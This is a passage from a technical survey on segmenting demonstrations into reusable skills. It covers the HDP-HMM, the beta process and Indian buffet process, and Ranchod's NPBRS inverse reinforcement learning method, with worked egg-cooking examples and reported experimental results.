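The problem comes from giving every demonstration exactly the same transition matrix, which the HDP doesn't require. Fox and colleagues had already described coupling several recordings under one shared HDP as naive, because it gives them all the same transitions between states. They also described a 2010 alternative by Saria and colleagues that builds on the HDP-HMM. In that model, every recording uses all of a finite set of topics to some extent, but each has its own topic frequencies and patterns over time.

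Fox and Jordan compare sharing one transition matrix across all demonstrations to a topic model that gives every document the same mixture of topics, which would defeat the purpose of having a mixture for each document. Their three-level model gives each demonstration its own matrix but still learns common orderings of skills through a typical row for each skill.

Suppose that in other recordings, stirring follows egg-cracking 90 times and frying follows it 10 times. A new cook then cracks two eggs and fries both. In the three-level model, let the typical row be 90% stirring and 10% frying, and let α, which controls how closely each row follows the typical one, be 2. After those two eggs, this model gives a 55% probability that the cook will fry the next one. A common matrix gives about 12%, because adding two moves to 100 barely changes the proportions.

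There is a less obvious difficulty with giving each demonstration its own matrix. The separate rows in the egg example belonged to whole tasks, while Fox and Jordan's belong to single demonstrations, and a short demonstration doesn't contain much evidence about its own row. Take 20 exits per task again, with a typical row of 50% stirring and 50% frying. Setting α to 2 gives exactly the uniform prior from before. These are the costs when we divide the same moves among different numbers of recordings:

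| Recordings per task | Eggs in each | Moves | Rewards for A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6.1 | 12.0 | 18 |
| 5 | 4 | 16.1 | 12.0 | 28 |
| 10 | 2 | 22.0 | 12.0 | 34 |

Using two copies of A under a common matrix comes to 33, so duplication is again slightly better when each recording has two eggs. Without duplication, the model has to learn afresh from each recording whether stirring or frying comes next, and the recording ends before this information is much use.

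A smaller α helps. At 0.2, the prior makes each row likely to favour one successor strongly, which can vary between recordings, and the total for two-egg recordings falls from 34 to 28. At 200, the prior keeps every row close to 50:50, and even a single long recording of each task brings the total to 38. Giving each demonstration its own matrix therefore protects shared skills only if α lets the matrices differ as much as the tasks do. The data can help to set α, but fixing it at a large value brings back most of the problem.

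Sorting the recordings by task and then fitting a separate HMM to each group doesn't solve the problem either. Fox and Jordan describe models of this kind, which other researchers have used for music and protein structure. The groups need different transition matrices but a shared library of skills, and these models give each group its own states as well as its own matrix. Cakes and fried eggs would then have separate egg-cracking skills from the start, however little data there was.

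### When a common matrix does little harm

If both tasks always go from egg-cracking to stirring, a common row is correct, and learning it once carries a smaller penalty than learning it twice (3.7 nats instead of 6.1, with 20 exits per task). A common matrix can also work well when tasks differ only slightly. Suppose stirring follows egg-cracking 60% of the time in one task and 40% in the other, and frying follows otherwise. Duplicating egg-cracking alone would no longer keep track of the task, because stirring and frying both occur in both tasks. The model would have to duplicate all three skills. With 1,000 exits per task, sharper rows would improve the fit by about 40 nats, but the three extra reward functions would add a penalty of 48. A researcher with recordings of small variations on one routine therefore has little reason to worry about duplication.

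Whether duplicating a shared skill helps also depends on the number of switches and on what comes before the skill. Suppose every recording starts with the cook taking an egg out of the fridge and cracking it, then either stirring or frying. Splitting A just moves the blurred row back one skill, because taking out the egg now has to lead to A₁ half the time and A₂ the other half. Duplication can't help in this case, however many recordings we have. With 20 of each task, it is worse by about 15 nats. Duplication helps only if something earlier in the recording shows which copy to use and the model can carry that information forward. If the cook cracks several eggs, the first stir or fry shows which copy to use, so the copies can start to help from the second egg. The criticism is thus most serious for long recordings that return to the same skill many times.

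Very informative actions reduce some of the harm, but not the incentive to duplicate skills. Suppose each action has a probability of 85% under the correct skill and 15% under the other. Starting from a blurred row that gives stirring and frying equal chances, three actions raise the probability of the correct skill to 99%. The row then has little influence on where we infer that one skill ends and the next begins. Informative actions also make merging less likely, because a slightly wrong reward fits them badly. But A₁ and A₂ have the same reward and predict the same actions, so clearer actions don't favour one explanation over the other. They only determine the weights more precisely, which raises the penalty for a second reward. If every step carried ten times as much information, that penalty would rise from 9.2 to 13.8 nats at 20 exits per task. The gain would still be 17.2 nats, so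 the model would still split egg-cracking in two.

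## Letting each demonstration choose its own skills: the beta process

Giving every demonstration its own skill transition matrix lets two recipes share one egg-cracking skill. But in the versions built on the HDP, every row of the matrix gives some probability to every skill in the library, so a model of someone frying eggs also allows kneading and whisking. A real recording contains only a few skills. *Sharing Features among Dynamical Systems with Beta Processes* (Fox, Jordan and colleagues, 2009) introduced a model in which each demonstration first selects a subset of a common library and then moves only among the selected skills. Fox and colleagues described the model in more detail in 2011.

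They were not doing IRL. Their recordings were series of measurements, such as the angles of a person's joints, with no actions or rewards. Each skill in their library is an autoregression, a rule that predicts the next measurements from the last ones:

yₜ = A yₜ₋₁ + noise

where each skill has its own matrix A and its own noise level. They call this model the BP-AR-HMM. The more general name, BP-HMM, covers versions with other kinds of skill, and Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris later used reward functions. The selection of skills works in the same way in all of them.

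### A coin for every skill

The "BP" stands for beta process, the prior on the library. It gives each skill k a coin that lands heads with probability ωₖ, the skill's inclusion probability. Each demonstration d tosses every coin once, and the heads are its skills:

f⁽ᵈ⁾ₖ = 1 with probability ωₖ, and 0 otherwise

Unlike the HDP's global weights, the inclusion probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the model allows every cook to both crack eggs and open the fridge.

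The library is unlimited, so there are infinitely many coins, yet each demonstration must get only a few heads. The beta process achieves this by making nearly all the coins extremely biased towards tails. The expected number of skills with an inclusion probability near ω is proportional to

α c ω⁻¹ (1 − ω)ᶜ⁻¹

Here α is the average number of skills per demonstration, and c is a concentration parameter. (This α is not the one in the HDP.) At c = 1 the formula is just α/ω. If a demonstration has three skills on average, the library looks like this:

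| Inclusion probability | Expected number of such skills | Expected number in one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.27 |
| Below 0.01 | Unlimited | 0.03 |

The last row contains infinitely many skills, but all of them together turn up in only about one demonstration in 33.

### Three cooks at a buffet

We never see the coins, only their effects on the demonstrations. Thibaux and Jordan (2007), in *Hierarchical Beta Processes and the Indian Buffet Process*, showed that averaging over the unknown coins gives the Indian buffet process, which is related to the beta process as the Chinese restaurant process is to the Dirichlet process. Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006), in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, explain that the metaphor comes from the lunchtime buffets of London's Indian restaurants, where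 the dishes seem never to run out. Customers are demonstrations and dishes are skills. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. When the ith customer arrives, they take

each dish that others have tried with probability mₖ / i

a Poisson number of new dishes, with mean α / i

where mₖ is the number of earlier customers who took dish k. At the Chinese restaurant each customer sits at one table, but here a customer can take several dishes.

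Suppose three cooks arrive and α = 2. The first cracks eggs and stirs, the second cracks eggs and fries, and the third cracks eggs and stirs.

| Cook | Cracking | Stirring | Frying | Probability of this many new skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | New | – | 0.27 (two) |
| 2 | Yes, 1/2 | No, 1/2 | New | 0.37 (one) |
| 3 | Yes, 2/3 | Yes, 1/3 | No, 2/3 | 0.51 (none) |

Multiplying everything in the table gives about 0.0019. The order in which the cooks arrive doesn't change this result, provided that we ignore the order in which we list the skills. Later cooks don't choose fewer skills on average, either. The third cook's expected number of skills is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 old ones plus 2/3 new ones, which is two again.

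The total number of skills grows slowly. Its expected value is α(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) for N demonstrations, or about 16 skills for a hundred demonstrations with three skills each. Ghahramani and colleagues did not want one parameter to control both the size of each selection and the overlap between selections, so they added a second, which corresponds to c. In the same example, c = 0.2 gives about 6 skills in total, with a lot of sharing, while c = 5 gives about 47. The 2011 model keeps c at 1.

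### Rows for the selected skills only

Once a demonstration has its skills, it draws its own transition matrix over them. The row for skill j is

M⁽ᵈ⁾ⱼ ~ Dirichlet(γ, …, γ + κ, …, γ)

with one entry for each selected skill and the extra κ on skill j itself, as in the sticky HDP-HMM. (γ is again a new quantity, which sets how evenly a row spreads its probability.) All other skills get probability zero. If a cook has selected cracking, stirring and frying, with γ = 1 and κ = 6, then on average cracking continues with probability 0.78 and gives way to stirring or frying with probability 0.11 each.

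Equivalently, we can draw the row by giving every possible move a random positive weight and dividing each weight by the total for the selected skills. If the weights for moving from cracking to cracking, stirring and frying are 6, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If we remove frying from the selection, the same weights give 0.67 and 0.33. We can therefore switch a skill on or off without redrawing the rest of the matrix, which is useful for the sampler.

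Fox and Jordan point out that this design also has the advantage of separating whether a demonstration uses a skill from how much it uses it. Suppose only one cook in a hundred whisks, but that cook whisks constantly. An HDP model with a matrix for each cook would start with a low probability of whisking at every switch, because whisking is rare overall. Under the beta process, the whisking coin rarely lands heads, but when it does, whisking starts out as likely as any of the cook's other skills.

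The egg recipes from earlier show what happens to duplicate skills. The cake cook selects cracking and stirring, and the other cook selects cracking and frying. If we count only moves between different skills, cracking can lead to only one skill in each recording, so its row of transition probabilities is already fixed. The model instead has to learn which skills each cook uses. If half the cooks stir and half fry, that takes two even coin tosses per recording, one for stirring and one for frying, or about 1.4 nats in total, however many eggs the cook cracks.

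A second copy of egg-cracking no longer improves the transitions, so it only adds penalties. Duplication under a common matrix narrowly beat a separate matrix for each recording when there were ten recordings of each recipe with two eggs in each. In that case, the second reward function still adds a penalty of 9.2 nats. With α and c at 1, the selections add about 26 more, because it is much easier to learn that everyone cracks eggs than to learn which ten recordings use which copy. If two cooks use the same skills in different orders, their selections are identical, but their separate rows still remove the reason to duplicate.

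### Switching skills on and off

The sampler has to work out the selections as well as the skill sequences. For a skill that other demonstrations also use, it proposes to flip the current answer, from yes to no or from no to yes. The odds in favour of "yes" are

mₖ / (N − mₖ) × P(recording | with skill k) / P(recording | without skill k)

where mₖ now counts the other demonstrations that have the skill. Suppose the sampler is considering whether our third cook fries. One of the other two cooks does, so the first factor is 1/2. If allowing for frying makes the third recording five times as probable, the odds are 2.5 to 1. The sampler then always accepts a flip to "yes" and accepts a flip to "no" 40% of the time. Both probabilities of the recording are sums over every possible skill sequence, so the sampler can decide whether the cook fries at all before deciding when.

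New skills enter through a birth move. With probability one half, the sampler proposes a skill that only this demonstration would have, drawing its parameters and its transition weights from the prior. Otherwise it proposes a death, which removes one of the skills unique to this demonstration. If the cook has no unique skills so far, the sampler accepts a birth with probability

min{1, (α/N) × P(recording | with the new skill) / P(recording | without it)}

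For three cooks and α = 2, the first factor is 2/3, so the sampler always accepts a new skill that makes the recording at least 1.5 times as probable. Once one cook has the skill, the sampler can propose it for the others. After updating the selections, the sampler redraws the skill sequences, transition rows and skill parameters much as for the HDP-HMM, except that it counts the moves between skills separately for each demonstration. It still pools the data on each skill from every recording that uses it.

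Skills drawn at random from the prior seldom fit well, as with new tables in Choi and Kim's sampler. With 12 measurements per time step, each skill has 222 parameters. In *Joint Modeling of Multiple Time Series via the Beta Process*, Fox, Hughes and colleagues (2014) got better proposals by fitting each new skill to a randomly chosen stretch of the recording. They also added moves that split one skill into two or merge two into one across many recordings at once.

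Merging skills was difficult because a sampler must account for the chance of undoing each move. Undoing a merge means splitting the skill into two copies and assigning each recording the first copy, the second or both. With about three options per recording, six recordings give 729 possibilities, so the chance of returning to the original one is small, and the sampler tends to reject even good merges. Fox and colleagues left the chance of undoing a move out of the calculation at first and phased it in over several thousand rounds, after which the sampler was valid again.

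### A short recording with a behaviour of its own

Fox and colleagues (2011) compared the beta process model with an HDP version that gives all series the same skills and transition matrix. They simulated three series of single numbers. When a skill has coefficient 0.8, each number tends to be close to 0.8 times the previous one, while a negative coefficient tends to reverse the sign from one number to the next.

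| Series | Length | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | −0.8, −0.4, 0.8 |
| 2 | 2,000 | −0.8, −0.4, 0.8 |
| 3 | 500 | −0.3, 0.8 |

The HDP version usually merged the −0.3 behaviour into the −0.4 behaviour, which it had learned from the two long series, so it mislabelled much of the third series. The beta process model was better at keeping the two behaviours apart. Fox and colleagues explain that it penalises not sharing a behaviour only in the selection of behaviours for each series. For three series with α at 1, giving series 3 its own behaviour adds 1.8 nats to that penalty, however often the series uses the behaviour, besides the usual penalty for extra parameters.

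To test prediction, they then simulated 100 new sets of three 1,000-step series. The log-likelihood of the new data was about 100 higher under the beta process model. This difference is surprisingly large for such similar coefficients. If both behaviours were equally noisy, using −0.4 instead of −0.3 would lose only about 5 nats over 1,000 steps. The rest may come from different noise levels, or from runs in which the HDP sampler made worse mistakes, since its scores had a long tail of low values.

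Fox and colleagues generated all three series with the same transition matrix between behaviours, so the HDP version's assumption of a shared matrix was correct. The experiment therefore demonstrates false merging, in which a model that requires identical skills across series can lose a rare behaviour that resembles a common one, even when the transitions are shared. It doesn't test the claim by Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris that a common matrix discourages reuse when a skill has different successors in different tasks. The HDP version typically used the 0.8 behaviour for all three series, so there was no duplicate for the beta process to remove.

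The two models also differ in two ways, because in the beta process version each series has its own selection of skills and its own transition matrix. The comparison didn't include an HDP model with a separate matrix for each series, which would have helped show which difference mattered.

### Six exercise routines

Fox and colleagues tested their method on six exercise routines from a public collection of motion-capture recordings, three by each of two people. The routines contained 12 types of exercise, including squats, jumping jacks, side twists and running in place. The researchers kept 12 measurements of body position and joint angles, averaged to ten readings a second, and used human labels only to check the results.

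The model grouped the jumping jacks from different recordings together, and did the same for side twists, arm circles and squats. It also found several movements that occurred in only one recording. Across a wide range of state counts, its labels agreed better with the human labels than those from an ordinary HMM or a clustering method that ignores order. Both of those methods pooled the recordings and tended to find nearly every behaviour in all of them.

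But the model split some exercises into separate skills, and the splits tended to match who was performing them. One subject did knee raises with a slight twist of the upper body against the raised knee, while the other swayed from side to side, and the model treated these as separate skills. It also split running, mostly by how the arms and upper body moved. The two people may well have been trying to do the same exercise. These duplicates have a different cause from the ones in the egg recipes. The model assumes that a skill has exactly the same parameters in every recording, so a difference in style can produce a second skill even if nothing in the transitions justifies one.

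Part of the problem was the sampler. The 2011 version started with five skills for each recording, 30 in all, and had trouble merging them. When Fox and colleagues returned to the six routines in 2014, they started from a single skill and used the new split, merge and birth moves. In the fragments they show, one main skill now accounted for jogging in both subjects and another for arm circles. Most of these runs reached a good segmentation in under two hours, while no run with the old birth moves came close within ten hours.

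Even the best result disagreed with the human labels on nearly 20% of the time steps. To find out whether the sampler or the model caused the errors, Fox and colleagues started some runs from the human labels. The sampler consistently relabelled side bends as twists, and putting the missing exercises back made the whole configuration less probable under the model, so the problem was in the model. The beta process makes false merging less likely, but it can't prevent it if the description of each movement is too crude to tell two exercises apart.

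The new sampler also made larger collections practical. On 124 recordings of sports and other physical activities, it found 33 behaviours within 24 hours. The old starting point would have created over 600 behaviours. These recordings had no human labels, so the quality of the 33 can only be judged by eye.

### Learning the recipe again each time

The beta process model shares skills across demonstrations but draws each demonstration's transition rows afresh. Take the earlier example of a new cook, after 90 moves from egg-cracking to stirring and 10 to frying in other recordings. If the cook uses all three skills and γ = 1, these are the probabilities that the next egg gets fried, with the three-level HDP model set up as before:

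| Model | No eggs seen yet | After frying two | After stirring two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common matrix | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Three-level HDP | 10% | 55% | 5% |
| Beta process | 50% | 75% | 25% |

The beta process model adapts quickly to an unusual cook, but its first prediction is even odds, and would remain so even after a million recordings in which stirring nearly always came next. Fox and colleagues infer γ and κ from all the recordings together, so the model can learn that skills generally last a long time, or that each skill tends to be followed by one particular skill, but not which one.

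The coins have a similar limitation, because each demonstration tosses each one independently of the others. If everyone who kneads dough also uses an oven, the model learns that both skills are fairly common, but not that they occur together. It also cannot represent that two demonstrations show the same recipe.

The loss is greatest for short recordings, as with any model that gives each demonstration its own transition matrix. A cook with six skills has a matrix with 30 free probabilities. If the cook uses each skill only once, the model can use only the actions to find where one skill ends and the next begins, even if a hundred other cooks used the skills in the same order.

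## Full reward functions under the beta process

The skills in Fox and colleagues' library predict how measurements change but don't represent what the agent is trying to achieve. In *Nonparametric bayesian reward segmentation for skill discovery using inverse reinforcement learning*, Ranchod, Rosman and Konidaris (2015) kept the beta process and gave each skill a reward function. Their method, NPBRS, takes unlabelled demonstrations and returns a library of reward functions, a policy for each one, and a skill label for every recorded step.

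Ranchod argues that a skill is defined by its objective. People catch balls with very different movements, depending on the ball's flight and their footing, but we recognise all of them as catching. The closest earlier method, by Niekum and colleagues in 2012, used the beta process model with autoregressions to segment demonstrations, then learned a movement policy for each skill. Ranchod objects that such policies are hard to reuse on a robot with different abilities or in a different environment. Given a reward function, another robot can work out its own movements. Unlike a single subgoal, a full reward function can also express "reach the flag but avoid the swamp".

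### Goals in place of linear dynamics

As in the BP-HMM, each demonstration d first selects its skills and draws its own transition matrix M⁽ᵈ⁾ over them. The agent then follows a softmax policy for the current skill's reward function, as in Surana and Srivastava's model, but the next skill comes from that demonstration's own matrix:

zₜ₊₁ ~ row zₜ of M⁽ᵈ⁾ One cook can go from cracking eggs to stirring and another from cracking eggs to frying, while the egg-cracking steps of both determine a single reward function.

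An autoregression mixes up what the agent does with how the world responds. NPBRS keeps them apart, because T is the same for every skill and only the Q values differ. Once we have the policies and the skill labels, the log-probability of the recorded actions is

Σ Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ,zₜ)

where the sums run over the demonstrations and their steps. As with the earlier models, the factors from T drop out, so unlikely traffic doesn't count against a skill.

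### Trying out a new skill

The sampler starts with every step in one skill. It then proposes to add, remove, split or merge skills, and accepts or rejects each proposal by comparing how well the old and new versions explain the recordings. Ranchod illustrates the first proposal with a diagram, and we can follow the same stages in the corridor.

Suppose a mouse starts on square 4, walks to the water and then walks to its nest. If we leave out the step off the water, there are six steps, one in each direction from each middle square. Let τ be 10, and let each skill give either the water or the nest a value from 0 to 1.

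| Stage | Skill A | Skill B | P(all six actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | Six steps, reward 0 | – | 0.016 |
| B added, first IRL | Four steps, nest worth 0.72 | Two steps, water worth 1 | 0.080 |
| Steps reassigned, second IRL | Three steps, nest worth 1 | Three steps, water worth 1 | 0.37 |

With only one skill, the best reward is zero, because the mouse leaves each square once in each direction. The sampler then creates skill B and anchors it to a stretch of the recording, here the first two steps. IRL on those steps gives a reward for the water. IRL on the other four gives a weaker reward for the nest, because one of them, the step left from square 2, leads away from the nest. That step has a probability of 0.25 under skill A and 0.87 under skill B, so the sampler moves it to B. After another run of IRL on each skill, the actions are about 24 times as probable as they were at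 the start. The sampler will probably accept B unless the prior's penalties for a new skill and a switch outweigh this gain.

In this diagram, each step goes to the skill that best predicts its action. The full sampler draws the labels with a backward and a forward pass, much as for the HDP-HMM, so the transition matrix also affects them. It then pools stretches with the same label from all the demonstrations and runs maximum entropy IRL on each pool. Finally, it solves for Q under each new reward function and scores the demonstrations again.

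### The price of full reward functions

Evaluating skill B took four runs of IRL in addition to the initial one. Each run has to solve a planning problem every time it adjusts the reward weights. If each run takes 50 adjustments, the four runs solve 200 planning problems for one proposal, and that work is wasted if the sampler rejects the proposal.

Fox and colleagues didn't need this computation, because their sampler can draw the coefficients of an autoregression directly from a known distribution. Michini and How did their planning in advance, but NPBRS can't, because there is no short list of candidates for full reward functions. It also fits each reward in full, whereas Choi and Kim took a single gradient step. Šošić and colleagues consider the model highly flexible but call this computation its major drawback. In 2026, Sheng and colleagues likewise wrote that Bayesian nonparametric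 IRL in general scales poorly.

Maximum entropy IRL also returns one best-fitting reward for each pool of steps. The samples can therefore show uncertainty about the number of skills and where they begin and end, but not about the rewards for a given segmentation. Surana and Srivastava's sampler, which uses Bayesian IRL, represents that uncertainty too.

### Cars and hoops

Ranchod and colleagues tested NPBRS on the highway and quadcopter simulations in which a single reward function had done badly. In each simulation, they trained one agent for each of three reward functions and made 16 demonstrations by switching between the agents at random. The quadcopter reward functions were for flying through hoops, avoiding them while staying near the ceiling, and avoiding them while staying near the ground.

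Both worlds are small enough for exact planning. The highway has 1,080 states, which combine five positions across the road, including the verges, with six possible distances to the nearest car in each of three lanes. The quadcopter's world has 11,664 states, which combine nine positions with six possible hoop arrangements in each of the next four slices of the corridor.

To isolate the effect of the reward functions, they used the same beta process prior and sampler for every segmentation method. Only the model of behaviour within a skill differed: a full reward function, a single subgoal state, or a linear rule for how the state changes. They ran the sampler ten times for 40 minutes each.

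To score a method, they had an agent follow, at each step, the policy of the skill that the method had inferred for that step. The agent earned reward according to the demonstrator's true goal at that moment. These are averages per 500-step demonstration (the number of skills is for the whole set):

| | Demonstrator | NPBRS | Subgoals | One reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway: reward | 39,093 | 37,832 | −5,660 | −14,453 |
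| Highway: switches | 7.1 | 9.2 | 45.1 | 0 |
| Highway: skills | 3 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Quadcopter: reward | 82,616 | 79,501 | −30,045 | 139 |
| Quadcopter: switches | 6.8 | 9.5 | 89.0 | 0 |
| Quadcopter: skills | 3 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 1 |

NPBRS earned about 97% of the demonstrator's reward on the highway and 96% with the quadcopter. The subgoal version lost points in both worlds, and with the quadcopter it did much worse than a single full reward. A quadcopter subgoal is a state such as "in the top left corner, with these four hoop arrangements ahead". The arrangements are random, so an agent can't plan to reach that state. The linear rule segmented the highway recordings badly, as Ranchod expected, because the driving doesn't follow linear dynamics. The linear rule isn't in the table because it predicts movement but doesn't provide a control policy.

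This is strong evidence that some behaviour needs more than a single target state. It doesn't show that subgoals fail in general, and Ranchod warns against that conclusion. Šošić and colleagues defended subgoals by arguing that an unlimited number of them can reproduce complex behaviour, but the sampler here settled on about three. More subgoals might have done better, although they wouldn't have made the traffic any more predictable.

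### Eight skills for three goals

NPBRS found about eight skills in each world, although the demonstrator had only three goals. Ranchod labels an inferred skill B if the demonstrator was pursuing goal B during more than half of its steps, so several skills can share a letter. In one quadcopter segmentation, NPBRS split goal B into three skills, B₁, B₂ and B₃.

This hardly lowers the reward scores, because three copies of a good policy score as well as one. Even a model that inferred a new skill for every time step could get a perfect score. The high scores therefore show that the inferred skills reproduce the behaviour, but not that the model identified repeated uses of a skill as the same skill.

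Ranchod attributes the surplus to many reward functions being able to explain the same behaviour. This explains how duplicates can exist, but not why the model would select three reward functions instead of one. Part of the reason may be how it compares proposals. Two rewards fitted separately will normally explain their own steps at least as well as one reward fitted to all of them. As Ranchod describes it, the comparison includes the beta process's penalty for using more skills, but no penalty for the extra reward weights. In the egg calculations, the penalty for a second set of weights stopped the model from splitting a skill when there was little data.

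The number of skills also changed when Ranchod reran the same two simulations for the 2017 thesis. NPBRS found 9.5 skills on the highway and 6 with the quadcopter, yet the rewards were almost the same as before, at 37,554 and 79,488. Either library could be used to learn how to drive, but the skill count isn't a reliable measure of how many goals the driver had.

NPBRS also makes small errors about when the demonstrator switched skills, where two skills lead to the same action. If there is a car some way ahead in the left-hand lane, a driver who wants to hit it and a driver who likes that lane may both start by moving left, and their actions don't show which goal each has until their choices differ. The three goals in each simulation were different enough to keep these stretches short. Ranchod expects more trouble with a large library of similar skills, where NPBRS would probably find another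 combination of skills that mimics the behaviour but switches at different points.

### No HDP-HMM to compare with

Ranchod chose the beta process because demonstrations of different tasks may not use the same skills or switch between them in the same way. The experiments don't test whether the beta process makes the model better at sharing skills than a common transition matrix would, because all the segmentation methods had the same beta process prior. Testing this would have required running an HDP-HMM with full reward functions on the same recordings.

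These recordings would also have been a poor test. All 16 demonstrations in each world came from the same random process, and Ranchod and colleagues describe no tasks that put the skills in different orders. Unlike with the egg recipes, a common matrix is correct for data like this, so it doesn't lead the model to duplicate a skill.

But NPBRS still found duplicates even though every demonstration had its own matrix, so a common matrix can't be their only cause, and removing it isn't enough to get one reward function per goal. The experiments support using full reward functions over single subgoals in these two worlds, but they don't show whether the beta process improves sharing.

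### Learning the environment from the same recordings

The 2015 version of NPBRS needs the environment dynamics T to compute Q. For a robot, T is usually unknown. In the thesis, Ranchod learned it from the demonstrations, using a set of decision trees for each state variable. The trees predict the change in a variable rather than its new value. For example, they might learn that a step forward adds 1 to a position, which also applies at positions that don't appear in the demonstrations.

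For the same number of steps, recordings of the switching agent gave a more accurate model than recordings of any single-goal agent, because T does not depend on the agent's goal and an agent with several goals visits more kinds of state. On the highway, the learned model predicted the whole next state correctly about 80% of the time, and individual variables 96% of the time. For the quadcopter, the figures were 47% and 88%.

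For continuous worlds, where a computer can't solve for the value of every state, Ranchod also switched to an IRL method that samples possible futures to a limited depth. If there is no reward within that depth, the planner has no basis for choosing between actions. Ranchod therefore built the rewards from very wide bell-shaped features centred on objects, so that the reward rises gradually as the agent approaches.

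There were two new simulations. In one, a boat either kept away from other boats or rammed them while preferring one side of the river. In the other, a robot arm moved two objects to a third place and back, in imitation of making coffee. These are the average rewards with the true dynamics and with learned ones:

| | Demonstrator | True T | Learned T | True goals | Skills found, true T | Skills found, learned T |
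|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 39,093 | 37,554 | 35,418 | 3 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Quadcopter | 82,616 | 79,488 | 78,235 | 3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Boat | 20,225 | 17,724 | 16,111 | 3 | 12.0 | 14.2 |
| Robot arm | 82,616 | 62,314 | 22,112 | 5 | 15.4 | 10.8 |

(The demonstrator's reward for the arm is identical to the quadcopter's, which may be a copying error, so it is safer to compare the two NPBRS figures in that row.)

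The quadcopter lost less than 2% of its reward with a model that predicted more than half of the next states incorrectly. The arm lost almost two thirds of its reward, although Ranchod considers its segmentation good. Ranchod concludes that segmentation tolerates errors in T better than planning does. This seems reasonable, because labelling a step correctly only requires identifying which skill makes the recorded action most likely, while an agent that carries out a plan can go further wrong with every step.

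The surplus of skills over goals was larger in the continuous worlds. Even with the true dynamics, NPBRS found four times as many skills as goals for the boat and about three times as many for the arm, so errors in the learned dynamics can't explain the surplus.

### Coffee, cocoa and sugar

Ranchod's last experiment used a real robot arm with seven joints. A person controlled it from a keyboard with 16 commands, each of which turned one joint by five degrees or opened or closed the hand. The person gave eight demonstrations, three of making coffee with sugar, three of making cocoa with sugar, and two of making a mocha with all three ingredients. The person also noted which skill was in use, but Ranchod used these notes only to check the results.

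NPBRS found one skill for moving to the pot, one for pouring, and two for moving to each ingredient's place, one with an open hand and one with a closed hand. The notes listed opening and closing the hand as separate skills, whereas NPBRS joined them to the movement that came next. These pairs are more useful than the duplicates on the highway, since fetching the sugar and putting it back are different tasks.

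Oddly, the segmentation included a short stretch of "move to the coffee" on the way from the cocoa to the sugar. When a person tried the sugar skill with the arm at the cocoa, the arm stayed where it was, and the person had to send it to the coffee first. Ranchod suggests that the sugar may have been too far away for the planner to find any reward, in which case a limitation of the planner affected how the skills could be combined.

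Ranchod then added the inferred skills to the keyboard controls and counted the commands needed for each drink:

| Controls available | Sugar water | Coffee and sugar | Cocoa and sugar | Mocha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic commands only | 101 | 203 | 209 | 336 |
| Basic commands and inferred skills | 5 | 10 | 11 | 16 |

Fewer commands give a person fewer chances to make a mistake, and could make it easier for a robot to find a plan by searching. With the 16 basic commands, there are about 10⁴⁰⁵ possible sequences that are 336 commands long. If we add eight skills, the sequences need only be 16 commands long, and there are about 10²² of them. Sugar water wasn't among the demonstrated drinks, so making it is a small example of using the skills for something new, though a person chose the sequence and the ingredients were in the same places as before. Ranchod notes that the thesis didn't test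 whether a robot could use the skills to learn tasks in other domains, or how much time it would waste on skills that were useless there.

Unlike the simulations, this experiment had tasks with different skill orders. After moving to the pot, for instance, the arm might return the coffee, the cocoa or the sugar, depending on the drink and how far the person had got. The segmentation Ranchod shows has a single "move to the pot" skill for all these cases, the kind of sharing the beta process should allow. But Ranchod didn't run an HDP-HMM on these recordings either, and an HDP-HMM might have shared the skill too.

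### From reward functions to options

A robot can use a reward function to work out how to carry out a skill, but it also needs conditions for starting and stopping it. In reinforcement learning, an *option* combines a policy with an initiation set, which contains the states where it can start, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. A planner can choose an option as if it were a single action.

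Cockcroft and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation*, built options from the output of NPBRS. They segmented the demonstrations, learned a reward function for each skill, and used the results to generate new trajectories. They then learned the initiation sets and termination conditions with one-class support vector machines, which draw a boundary around a set of examples without needing counterexamples. That suits this problem because a trajectory contains states where the agent used a skill, but states where it couldn't have used the skill aren't marked.

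They demonstrated the method with an autonomous agent in the four rooms domain, a simple grid world of rooms joined by doorways. In the drink-making experiment, a person had to choose the skills.

Later researchers also tried to find skills without running IRL inside a sampler. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (Villecroze, Braviner and colleagues, 2022) learns options from demonstrations by variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. It adds nonparametric methods because earlier techniques needed the user to fix the number of skills. The skills it learns are policies, though, so they don't provide the separate statement of a goal that Ranchod wanted to transfer between robots.

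The NPBRS library is also flat. It can contain "move to the pot" and "pour", but not "add sugar" as a skill made up of other skills. Ranchod left this for future work, and Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) took it up in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*. Their method segments recordings by what the agent sees, so it doesn't need to know the actions. It then builds a grammar by replacing each pair of neighbouring skills that occurs more than once with a new symbol. These symbols can form pairs in turn, which creates higher levels. The paper lists explicit rewards among the requirements of NPBRS, but NPBRS infers its rewards.

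One of their data sets contains six kinds of task in Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on *Minecraft*. The tasks use five skills in different orders. The average overlap between inferred and true segments was 62%, compared with 56% and 49% for two other methods that also received the actions and the correct order of the subtasks, but these differences are within the margin of error. In a separate test, an agent that used the hierarchy learned more quickly how to make a wooden pickaxe than one that had only the individual skills. The agent still needed recorded actions to learn how to carry out each skill. Harvey and colleagues don't recover reward functions, and they have to set a maximum number of skills.

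Their grammar is very sensitive to segmentation errors, because it treats two sequences as different if a single label differs. On the six Craftax tasks, it produced 13 different hierarchies, whereas the true labels gave five. In *Minecraft*, with 44 skills, it produced a different hierarchy for each of the 500 recordings. A library that represents one goal as B₁, B₂ and B₃ would cause the same problem, since the grammar would treat "B₁, then C" and "B₂, then C" as different routines even though they are the same.

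## Letting the next skill depend on state, history or task

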